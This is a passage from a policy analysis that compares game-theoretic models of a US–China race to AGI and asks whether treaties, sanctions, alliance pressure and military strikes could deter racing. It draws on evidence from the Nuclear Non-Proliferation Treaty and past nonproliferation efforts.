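If earnings are the same at either pace, restraint now holds easily, because 10 is more than 0.1 × 20. A cheat has a head start for only one round, with a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round, but the risk it creates lasts until somebody builds AGI.

This assumes that the rival notices after one round. If noticing takes k rounds, the head start is worth (1 − pᵏ) × 20. The pact therefore holds with a delay of six rounds (9.4 < 10) but fails with seven (10.4 > 10). How quickly states discover cheating can matter as much as whether they discover it.

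### Four strategic worlds

The two countries in RAND's game are identical, whereas the United States and China may not be equally close to ASI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Uncontrolled ASI is worth −C. Racing has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, whereas pausing has no such risk. They take the 15 percent figure loosely from expert surveys.

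If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. A racer gains ground on a rival that pauses, and the size of the gain depends on b = (1 − s)/σ. The appendix derives the cost C at which each state prefers to pause.

| State | If the rival pauses, pause when C is at least | If the rival races, pause when C is at least |
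|---|---|---|
| Leader | [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−b))(1 − P) − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)](e^b − 1)(1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−b))P − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)](e^b − 1)P − 1 |

These thresholds divide the possible races into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, either outcome is stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The next table applies the formulas to the values of W and σ in the paper's charts, both when the states are level and when one leads by 0.2.

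| W | σ | Lead | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | C below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | C below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | C below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.6 | – | Above 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | C below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C below 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |

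Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners then gains a racer less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

A lead has a mixed effect on the prospects for a pause. In the first two rows, evenly matched states could agree to pause once C reached 1.6, but a laggard that was 0.2 behind would refuse until C reached 3.6. Beyond that point trust would not be a problem, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. The models differ on weak laggards. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

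Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence that C exceeds the threshold, because a government could fund a safety institute and still think that catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

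### Dominance as an assumption

Neither model can be used to estimate how likely dominance is. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country builds AGI, whatever pace the two countries choose, and they include the size of its reward in A and B. The possible extensions they list include races with more players, unequal payoffs and AGI that never arrives.

The preprint has a less obvious version of the same problem. When both states pause, the leader's and laggard's chances of winning still add up to one, so the "moratorium" works like a slower, perfectly safe race. A real moratorium would leave the race unfinished for as long as states kept to it. In the equations, somebody wins safely 85 percent of the time if both race and 100 percent of the time if both pause, so if W is 1, pausing makes a safe, all-powerful winner more likely.

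W also combines what a government expects victory to bring with what victory actually brings, and a fuller model would have to separate the two. A government decides whether to race based on its expectations, which may be wrong. Whether victory actually brings dominance depends on other things, such as the economic feedback in Sytsma's simulations and whether other countries' weapons survive. A state might therefore race for dominance that victory wouldn't bring, or become dominant without having tried to.

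Both games also leave out third countries and anything other states might do to a racer. Katzke and Futerman do count the risk of an attack on the leader's project among the reasons not to race, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much the threat of one would deter a leader.

### A deterrence inequality

The missing terms fit into one inequality, offered as an illustration. A threat deters a state from racing when

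Δp × V < q × r × L

On the left side, Δp is how much racing raises the chance of winning, and V is the value of winning. This side is the same as RAND's temptation, with Δp replacing 0.5 − x and V replacing A − B. On the right side, q is the chance that others detect the race, r is the chance that they respond, and L is the loss that their response imposes.

If Δp = 0.2, V = 100, r = 0.5 and L = 60, the threat works when the chance of detection is 0.8 (20 < 24) but fails when it is 0.6 (20 > 18). The break-even chance is two-thirds. A state that also fears an uncontrolled AI needs less deterring, because c is added to the threat on the right side of the inequality. With c = 5, a 0.6 chance of detection is enough (20 < 23).

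If the prize for winning is as large as 200, a threat of this size fails even when detection is certain (40 > 30). This is a problem for modest sanctions, because dominance is about as large a prize as a state could hope for.

False alarms also weaken threats. If others punish an innocent state with probability f × r, the right side becomes (q − f) × r × L. A detection probability of 0.8 with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 then deters no better than a detection probability of 0.6 with no false alarms. More intrusive inspections might reduce both missed detections and false alarms, but they could also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by Coe and Vaynman, who identify this trade-off as the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to be easier to monitor than most military technology because it would need enormous data centres, but they admit that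 this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

The inequality gives a yes-or-no answer for one state, but a risk estimate requires a probability. One way to get a probability is to treat V as unknown. If V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, a detection rate of 0.6 deters the 40 percent of leaders who value winning at less than 90. A rate of 0.8 deters the 70 percent who value it at less than 120, which would reduce the chance of a race from 60 to 30 percent. These figures assume that opponents respond before the leader can disarm them. After that, L may be close to zero, however firmly they intended to punish the leader.

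### Sanctions and shared technology

Some race models already include penalties. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If they are twice as fast and the risk of disaster is between 50 and 83 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would do better under safe development. Below 50 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk for the group as well.

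Safe developers in the model can slow an unsafe rival, but doing so also slows them. If the sanction stops both sides, safe behaviour wins throughout the dilemma range. Weaker sanctions are much less effective. For a race of 100 rounds with a large prize, the paper's condition implies that halving the rival's speed helps only when the risk is above 75 percent, and cutting it by 95 percent helps only when the risk is above 55 percent. Copying an unsafe rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, makes no difference.

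Han and colleagues warn that punishment can also suppress innovation where the risk is low. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem. Their results fit companies better than states, since a government choosing whether to race for AGI has few predecessors to copy. In their model, a disaster also hits only the careless developer, which is much easier to tolerate than the shared catastrophe in the other models.

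A leader might also offer its rival technology in return for leaving the race. In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader gives it one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. The distance between them stays the same, and if either side cheats, the race resumes. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build weapons.

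When the stakes are high, the pact may work only at certain gaps between the leader and the laggard. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, while a leader three or more ahead has too little to fear and stops sharing, so the pact works only at a gap of two. If the loser's cost falls from 4 to 1 per period, no gap works, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share in order to avoid one.

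Sharing technology can persuade a laggard not to race when offering cash cannot. A laggard that accepts money falls further behind, and once it can no longer threaten to race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. Stafford and Trager also find that some pacts survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research, because when transformative AI is probably far away, a laggard that receives discoveries for free gains little by paying for its own.

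This pact ends the race by guaranteeing that the leader gets there first, so it could prevent a race without preventing dominance. If R is the chance of a race, then

P(dominance) = R × P(dominance if there is a race) + (1 − R) × P(dominance if there is none)

As an invented example, suppose a measure lowers R, the probability of a race, from 60 to 30 percent. If dominance follows 20 percent of races and 10 percent of the alternatives, the total risk of dominance falls from 16 to 13 percent. If the alternative is instead a pact that gives the leader victory, and dominance follows 25 percent of the time, the total risk rises from 22 to 23.5 percent. Lowering R therefore reduces the total risk only if dominance is less likely under the alternative than after a race, and none of the racing games includes that comparison.

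### What a full model needs

States have long experience with inspections, sanctions and alliances, so history provides some evidence on detection, response and loss. It provides much less on how uncertain the path to AGI is, or on how often the winner would become dominant.

| Parameter | Meaning | Do laws, norms or threats move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead | Laws do, through export controls and compulsory licensing. Threats might force the leader to share |
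| Value of winning (V, W or A − B) | What a state expects to gain by coming first instead of second | Norms against conquest and laws on sharing can lower it. Fear of subjugation raises it |
| Extra chance of winning (Δp) | How much racing improves a state's odds | Sanctions that slow the racer lower it |
| Uncertainty (σ) | How far a lead falls short of guaranteeing victory | Hardly, since it depends mainly on the technology |
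| Cost of uncontrolled AI (c or C) | The damage a state expects from unsafe development | Norms and expert warnings can change the estimate. Liability laws add a cost for companies |
| Earnings before AGI (H, F and D) | What each pace brings in the meantime | Laws do, through subsidies, procurement and trade rules |
| Chance that AGI arrives in a round (1 − p) | How soon the race may end | Agreed limits on research or computing power could lower it |
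| Detection (q) and its delay (k) | Whether and how fast others notice a race | Inspection agreements and whistleblower laws raise q and shorten k |
| False alarms (f) | The chance that others accuse an innocent state | Better inspections lower it |
| Response (r) | The chance that others punish a racer they have detected | Alliance commitments and norms of enforcement raise it |
| Loss (L) | The harm that punishment does to the racer | Threats set it, up to what the threatening states can carry out |
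| Response time | Whether punishment comes before the leader is out of reach | Preparing a joint response in advance shortens it |
| Number of actors (n) | How many can race, punish or join a coalition | Mergers and joint projects reduce the number of racers. Alliances add states that can punish |
| Chance of dominance after a race | How often the winner escapes all checks | Licensing laws and allied counter-threats may lower it |
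| Chance of dominance without a race | How often one actor becomes dominant anyway | The terms of a deal matter most, especially whether it guarantees the leader's victory |

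## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

More than 180 countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to acquire nuclear weapons. This makes the treaty the obvious case for studying how a law affects states that might want a decisive weapon, and researchers have tried more than a dozen times to measure that effect. The best attempt suggests that membership makes a high-risk state much less likely to pursue a bomb. Selection might still explain much of that result, and the treaty has never been a serious test of whether a law can restrain states that are already ahead.

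### A bargain with five exceptions

New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces the core of the treaty to the Irish Resolution, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1961. The resolution proposed that states with nuclear weapons should not pass them on and that states without them should not acquire them. These two proposals became the first two articles of the NPT, which states began signing in 1968 and which came into force in 1970.

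The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon by 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear state. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, the five promised in return to work towards disarmament and to help the others with peaceful nuclear technology. Many non-nuclear states thought this was a bad deal, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

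Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, explain that the treaty included a disarmament promise because few people at the time thought other states would give up nuclear weapons indefinitely while five countries kept theirs. Relatively little disarmament followed. Much like Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing pact, the treaty limited the number of entrants and left the leaders ahead.

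### What the inspectors check

Each non-nuclear member has to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear activities. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they measure on site and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a state diverts that much separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect it within about a month. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection.

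*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, lists three factors that may keep an arms control agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection, and the response. In the deterrence inequality above, these are q, k and r. Inspections provide only the first two. The treaty sets no penalty for cheating. The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the permanent seats and can each veto a response.

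### Forecasts of a crowded nuclear world

According to New Paradigms Forum, most observers expected the number of nuclear states to "skyrocket" when the Irish Resolution passed. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. If we count Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, and there are nine now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left.

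The gap between Kennedy's figure of 15 or 20 nuclear powers and the actual seven is not a reliable measure of the NPT's effect. His figure for 1970 was already four too high, and the treaty only came into force that year. Some governments may have held back before then because they expected the treaty, but its inspections can't have stopped them.

His forecast was also a warning about what would happen "unless we are successful" in preventing it, and its accuracy is hard to judge. Many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one, because it was expensive or because they had an American or Soviet security guarantee. The treaty's effect depends on how many states would have had the bomb without it, which the forecasts don't establish. Assuming seven states had the bomb in 1975, the treaty prevented one nuclear power if there would otherwise have been eight, and 13 if there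 would have been 20.

### Members and non-members

The alternative is to compare states inside the treaty with states outside it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains why this is hard. Some countries joined because they had no interest in the bomb and wanted access to nuclear technology. Others wanted the bomb but joined under pressure from allies, and then inspections and the threat of sanctions or force prevented them from building it. In a third group, a new government with nuclear ambitions inherited a treaty that its predecessor had signed and could not leave without drawing attention to its plans. The treaty constrains only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

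Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country and year, they look at whether the country was pursuing nuclear weapons and whether it acquired them. They first estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT. They then match member country-years with non-member country-years that are similar on that estimate and other variables, and run a regression on the matched sample.

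Suppose two countries have similar rivals and the model gives each a 70 percent chance of having ratified by 1975, but only one has. If the model captures how much each government wants the bomb, comparing their later behavior gives better evidence of the treaty's effect than comparing Norway with Pakistan.

The estimated chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, a difference of about 5.5 points, or 83 percent. These figures are for states at high risk of proliferation, which CSIS does not mention when it quotes them. If 20 states are at high risk, the difference means about one fewer weapons programme in any given year. Applying it to all 185 or so non-nuclear members would give about ten fewer, which is an overestimate because many of those countries would never have tried.

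Earlier results were much less consistent. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 statistical studies. Six found that proliferation was less common among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) mainly emphasised other causes, such as threats from rivals and the lack of a great-power security guarantee. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the international system as a whole.

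Jo and Gartzke's two findings concern different questions. Comparing members with non-members shows what joining does to a country in a world where the treaty already exists, but it doesn't show what the world would look like without the treaty. A country outside the NPT may feel safer because its neighbours are inside, in which case the comparison understates the treaty's total effect. The comparison group is also unusual, since by 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were still outside, and three of those four had nuclear weapons.

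The data are also poor. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended. Because few countries have acquired the bomb, CSIS warns that recoding a handful of events can change a study's conclusions. It doubts that statistics will ever settle the matter, but considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's result strong evidence if the bias from unmeasured variables is limited. Their own tests suggest that this bias would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the effect.

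A smaller bias could still shrink the effect a lot. Von Stein's estimates attribute 31 to 95 percent of the apparent effect of the International Monetary Fund's rule to selection. If selection that Fuhrmann and Lupu missed accounted for the same share of their 5.5 points, the treaty's real effect would be between 0.3 and 3.8 points. This is a harsh test, since they have already removed some of the selection and the two treaties have little in common, but it gives some idea of how far the estimate could fall without changing sign.

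Even pure selection, where an institution only sorts states by their preferences, may have some value. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such institutions together can give other states useful information. For example, other governments learned something about India's plans from its refusal to sign the NPT. For the deterrence inequality, a treaty might therefore help others notice a racer even if it never changes a member's mind.

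### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Three members show how a state can seek the bomb while belonging to the treaty. Iraq ratified in 1969 and accepted inspections, but in practice inspectors checked only the material and sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. Inspectors had been likely to detect misuse of declared material but very unlikely to detect anything else. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that agree to it.

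North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the decision, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. Building a bomb from scratch takes much longer, but a state can do most of the work before it gives notice.

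Iran got close to a nuclear weapon without leaving the treaty. The treaty does not ban enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent, but most of the effort goes into the early stages, so a state with 60 percent material has little enrichment left to do. Analysts call this latent capability. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

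Latent capability is the most worrying of these problems for a limit on advanced AI. A company could train a very capable model for permitted uses and then be only a short step from a forbidden use. Even if inspectors saw everything, other states might have too little time to respond.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021) says that North Korea was the only state to withdraw from the treaty in half a century, and that no country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is slightly overstated. American intelligence agencies thought in the 1990s that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, produced after it joined the treaty but before inspections began.

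A rule can still affect a state that violates it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* separates compliance from effectiveness and allows that even rules states often break can change what they do. Iraq had to build in secret, which probably made its programme slower and more expensive. Delay matters in a race, but a study that records only whether a state was pursuing a weapon would not capture that delay.

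### How treaties do in general

The NPT might be an unusually good treaty, or an unusually lucky one. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined treaties more broadly. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to be pooled, yielding 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

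Studies of child labour and studies of trade measure different things, so the researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) and averaged the results within six fields. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour.

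A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that lowers a risk by 20 points with a standard error of 10 has a Z of 2, and so does one that lowers it by 2 points with a standard error of 1. The review therefore provides no risk difference that a model of the AI race could use. A null average for security treaties is also weak evidence about any particular one. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", a weaker claim than the original paper's title makes.

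The most relevant finding is that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains that enforcement here means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty. Before the analysis, the researchers had planned to compare treaties by field and by enforcement, but their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, used a broader idea of enforcement that included "naming and shaming".

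That comparison has its own selection problem, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Enforcement would then look effective even if it did nothing. Selection may also explain why the review found larger effects when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. The review suggests that negotiations themselves change what governments do, but countries might also sign just after changing course for other reasons, as von Stein found with the IMF.

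The NPT fits this pattern badly. It has elaborate oversight and no fixed penalty, so the review's findings imply that it should have had little effect, yet Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate a large one. One explanation is that enforcement comes from outside the treaty's text, because some states have been willing to back it with sanctions and force. In that case, the 5.5 points combine the effects of the law and the threats behind it, as with the World Trade Organization, and a model that added a separate effect for counter-threats would count part of their effect twice.

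### Why the leaders are a different case

The NPT is mainly useful for estimating the number of actors (n) in a model of the race, because it provides evidence on how likely a state without a programme is to start one. Its inspections also provide some evidence on detection and delay. The treaty would be a reasonable comparison for an agreement that kept middle powers or new companies from starting AGI projects, provided that inspectors could count chips as well as they count plutonium.

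A treaty that keeps states out of the race could raise the risk that one actor becomes dominant. Fewer entrants make the race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but states that never enter may be unable to stop the winner. Suppose four states each have an independent 20 percent chance of stopping a leader that seeks dominance. The chance that all four fail is 41 percent. If a treaty leaves only two such states, the chance that both fail rises to 64 percent.

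Applying the 83 percent reduction to a rule that bound the leaders in AI would be a mistake. Most non-nuclear states gave up a weapon they did not have, and they received technology in return. A leader in AI would be giving up an advantage it already held, and it is unclear what anyone could offer of equal value. The strongest states also had a reason to enforce the NPT, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Under a rule against leaders, the strongest states would be the ones facing punishment, and the Security Council veto would protect them.

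South Africa is the closest to a counterexample, because it gave up the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. But it was never a leading nuclear power, and it dismantled the bombs before it joined.

The treaty contains one rule for the nuclear-weapon states, the promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article VI sets no numerical targets, deadline or penalty. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. The world's stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986, and the large cuts came only as the Cold War ended. A stricter rule might have worked better, but the nuclear-weapon states would have had to agree to it.

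## Sanctions, alliance pressure and attacks against nuclear programmes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalty for cheating, so governments have imposed their own. Since the Second World War they have cut off aid and trade, threatened to abandon allies and bombed reactors to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. These are the best-documented threats against states approaching a decisive weapon. They worked best when the target depended on the state threatening it, and a country leading the world in AI might not depend on any other state that much.

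### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Sanctions seem to fail if we count only the ones that governments impose. The political scientist Nicholas Miller compiled cases of American sanctions against nuclear programmes for his book *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures included the sanctions against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. With so few cases, chance alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 33 percent.

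Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this count misses the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. A government that relies on American trade, aid or troops, and expects to lose them if it starts a nuclear programme, will not start one, so the United States never has to punish it. The governments that start anyway, and so face sanctions, are mostly those with little to lose.

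Suppose that 40 governments want nuclear weapons, and 30 of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions deters 27 of the 30 from starting a programme. The other three start because they hope to escape punishment, and the ten independent governments start because sanctions would hardly hurt them. The United States sanctions all 13, and two of the three dependent governments give up. Anyone counting only the sanctions imposed would report a success rate of 2 in 13, or 15 percent, although the policy prevented or ended 29 of 40 programmes. If the threat had deterred all 30 dependent governments, the reported rate would have been zero.

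A nearly useless threat could also produce the same record. If those 27 governments never wanted a bomb, the policy stopped only two programmes. We therefore can't judge from a low success rate for imposed sanctions whether the threat of sanctions works.

Miller looks for the deterred states in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish any state that took certain steps towards a bomb. If the threat of punishment deters states, dependence on the United States should have begun to matter more at about that time. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, reports that dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the laws passed, and that this largely explains why new programmes became rarer.

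New nuclear programmes did become rarer. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a 2014 profile written just after he finished his thesis, reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did between 1980 and 2014, a fall from about one every two years to about one every 17. The countries involved also changed. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller's list of American friends that sought the bomb before the policy hardened: South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France. The more recent seekers were Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Libya, all outside the American sphere of influence.

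The change in which countries started programmes is better evidence than the fall in the number of programmes. New programmes might have become rarer because most governments that wanted one had already tried, but that wouldn't explain why America's friends in particular dropped out. Their dependence on the United States would explain it, but so would a declining need for a bomb, which is much harder to rule out.

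Other restraints arrived at almost the same time. The NPT came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Matthew Fuhrmann, who co-wrote the best of the NPT studies, points out in the roundtable that Miller's before-and-after comparison may reflect the treaty's effect. Dividing the sample at 1970 instead of 1976 would reclassify only six of its 50 years, so the data can hardly separate the treaty's effect from that of sanctions. However, Miller finds the same pattern whether or not he accounts for each state's NPT membership. Fuhrmann accepts this as evidence that sanctions have an effect of their own, but accounting for membership doesn't remove any effect that the treaty had on members and non-members alike.

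The threat has also depended on the United States' other goals. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and stopped pressing it hard about its nuclear weapons programme, which lowered r in the deterrence inequality.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. Those 25 years without sanctions could mean that the threat of sanctions deterred every partner that wanted a bomb, or that no partner wanted one.

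### Allies who wanted a bomb anyway

Nuclear weapons should be less useful to a state that an ally has promised to protect. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this with a statistical comparison of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

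Yet a guarantee alone often failed to keep states from exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites Gene Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients (44 percent) did so during the Cold War, including countries that hosted large numbers of American troops. The two findings are compatible, because the United States tended to protect states in danger, which had the most reason to want a bomb. Without protection, the share might have been even higher.

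*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) traces West Germany's interest in a nuclear bomb from 1954 to 1969. The country had about as strong a guarantee as the United States has ever given. A formal treaty promised its defence, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers were stationed there, and its own troops had physical access to American nuclear weapons on its soil. Gerzhoy argues that a state in danger wants a bomb as insurance because it can never be sure its protector will stay. To stop it, the protector has to threaten to leave if the state goes ahead and also convince it that protection will continue if it does not.

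The promise mattered as much as the threat. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for allies to share control of a nuclear fleet. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Miller finds Gerzhoy's argument convincing, but notes that Gerzhoy never establishes how many troops or how much consultation it takes to reassure an ally. Miller also asks why West Germany did not foresee the pressure, and suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s.

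South Korea and Taiwan fit that explanation, since both began their programmes before Congress acted. In 1975 and 1976 American officials pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, warning that it could lose loans and military support, and South Korea did so. Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop its work on plutonium but later resumed it in secret. The United States made Taiwan close its main research reactor in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected.

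Taiwan may have believed the American threats all along. In the roundtable, Julia Macdonald suggests that it might have carried on because it expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could hide the work. The first possibility calls for another term in the deterrence inequality. Let a be the chance that a state suffers the loss even if it holds back. The threat then works when

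Δp × V < (q × r − a) × L

With the earlier values (a temptation of 20, a detection chance of 0.8, a response chance of 0.5 and a loss of 60), the threat works because the expected loss of 24 exceeds the temptation. If there is also a 10 percent chance of abandonment regardless of behaviour, misbehaving adds only 18 to the expected loss, and the threat fails. Allies' doubts about a protector can therefore weaken its threats.

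Rewards have the same weakness. Miller thinks they work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe replies in the roundtable that American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits anyway. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) describes a similar problem with adversaries. Iraq, Libya and Ukraine were all attacked after giving up nuclear weapons or programmes, so other governments may conclude that restraint won't keep them safe. Some have also learned to shield their economies from American sanctions. Miller expects the United States to keep its influence over allies such as Japan and South Korea, which rely on it for defence, but to have less influence over Iran.

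Sanctions and alliance pressure also overlap. In South Korea, the same officials threatened to withhold both loans and military support in the same talks, so a model that estimated a separate effect for each would count that case twice.

### Bombing reactors

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds some evidence that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

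The peacetime evidence comes from just two cases, Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each put their main nuclear facilities in one place. The Osirak raid also frightened France, which had built the reactor, into refusing further help to Iraq's nuclear programme, and that refusal caused some of the delay.

It is unclear whether the raid kept Iraq from a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was very inefficient. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

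These findings disagree less than they seem to. The raid probably lengthened the time Iraq would need to make a bomb once it tried, but it also seems to have made Iraq try much harder. The raid would count as a success if measured by the equipment it damaged, but might count as a failure if measured by how near Iraq was to a bomb in 1991. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor.

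Kreps and Fuhrmann describe a dilemma for attackers. The attacks that produced a delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least excuse. However, their *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* compared attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, and found no support for the idea that fear of condemnation or retaliation prevents attacks. States were more likely to strike when they thought the target might use a nuclear weapon or behave aggressively in other ways.

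### The 2025 strikes on Iran

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile attacks in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes followed direct fighting, so the reasoning held up even though the prediction failed.

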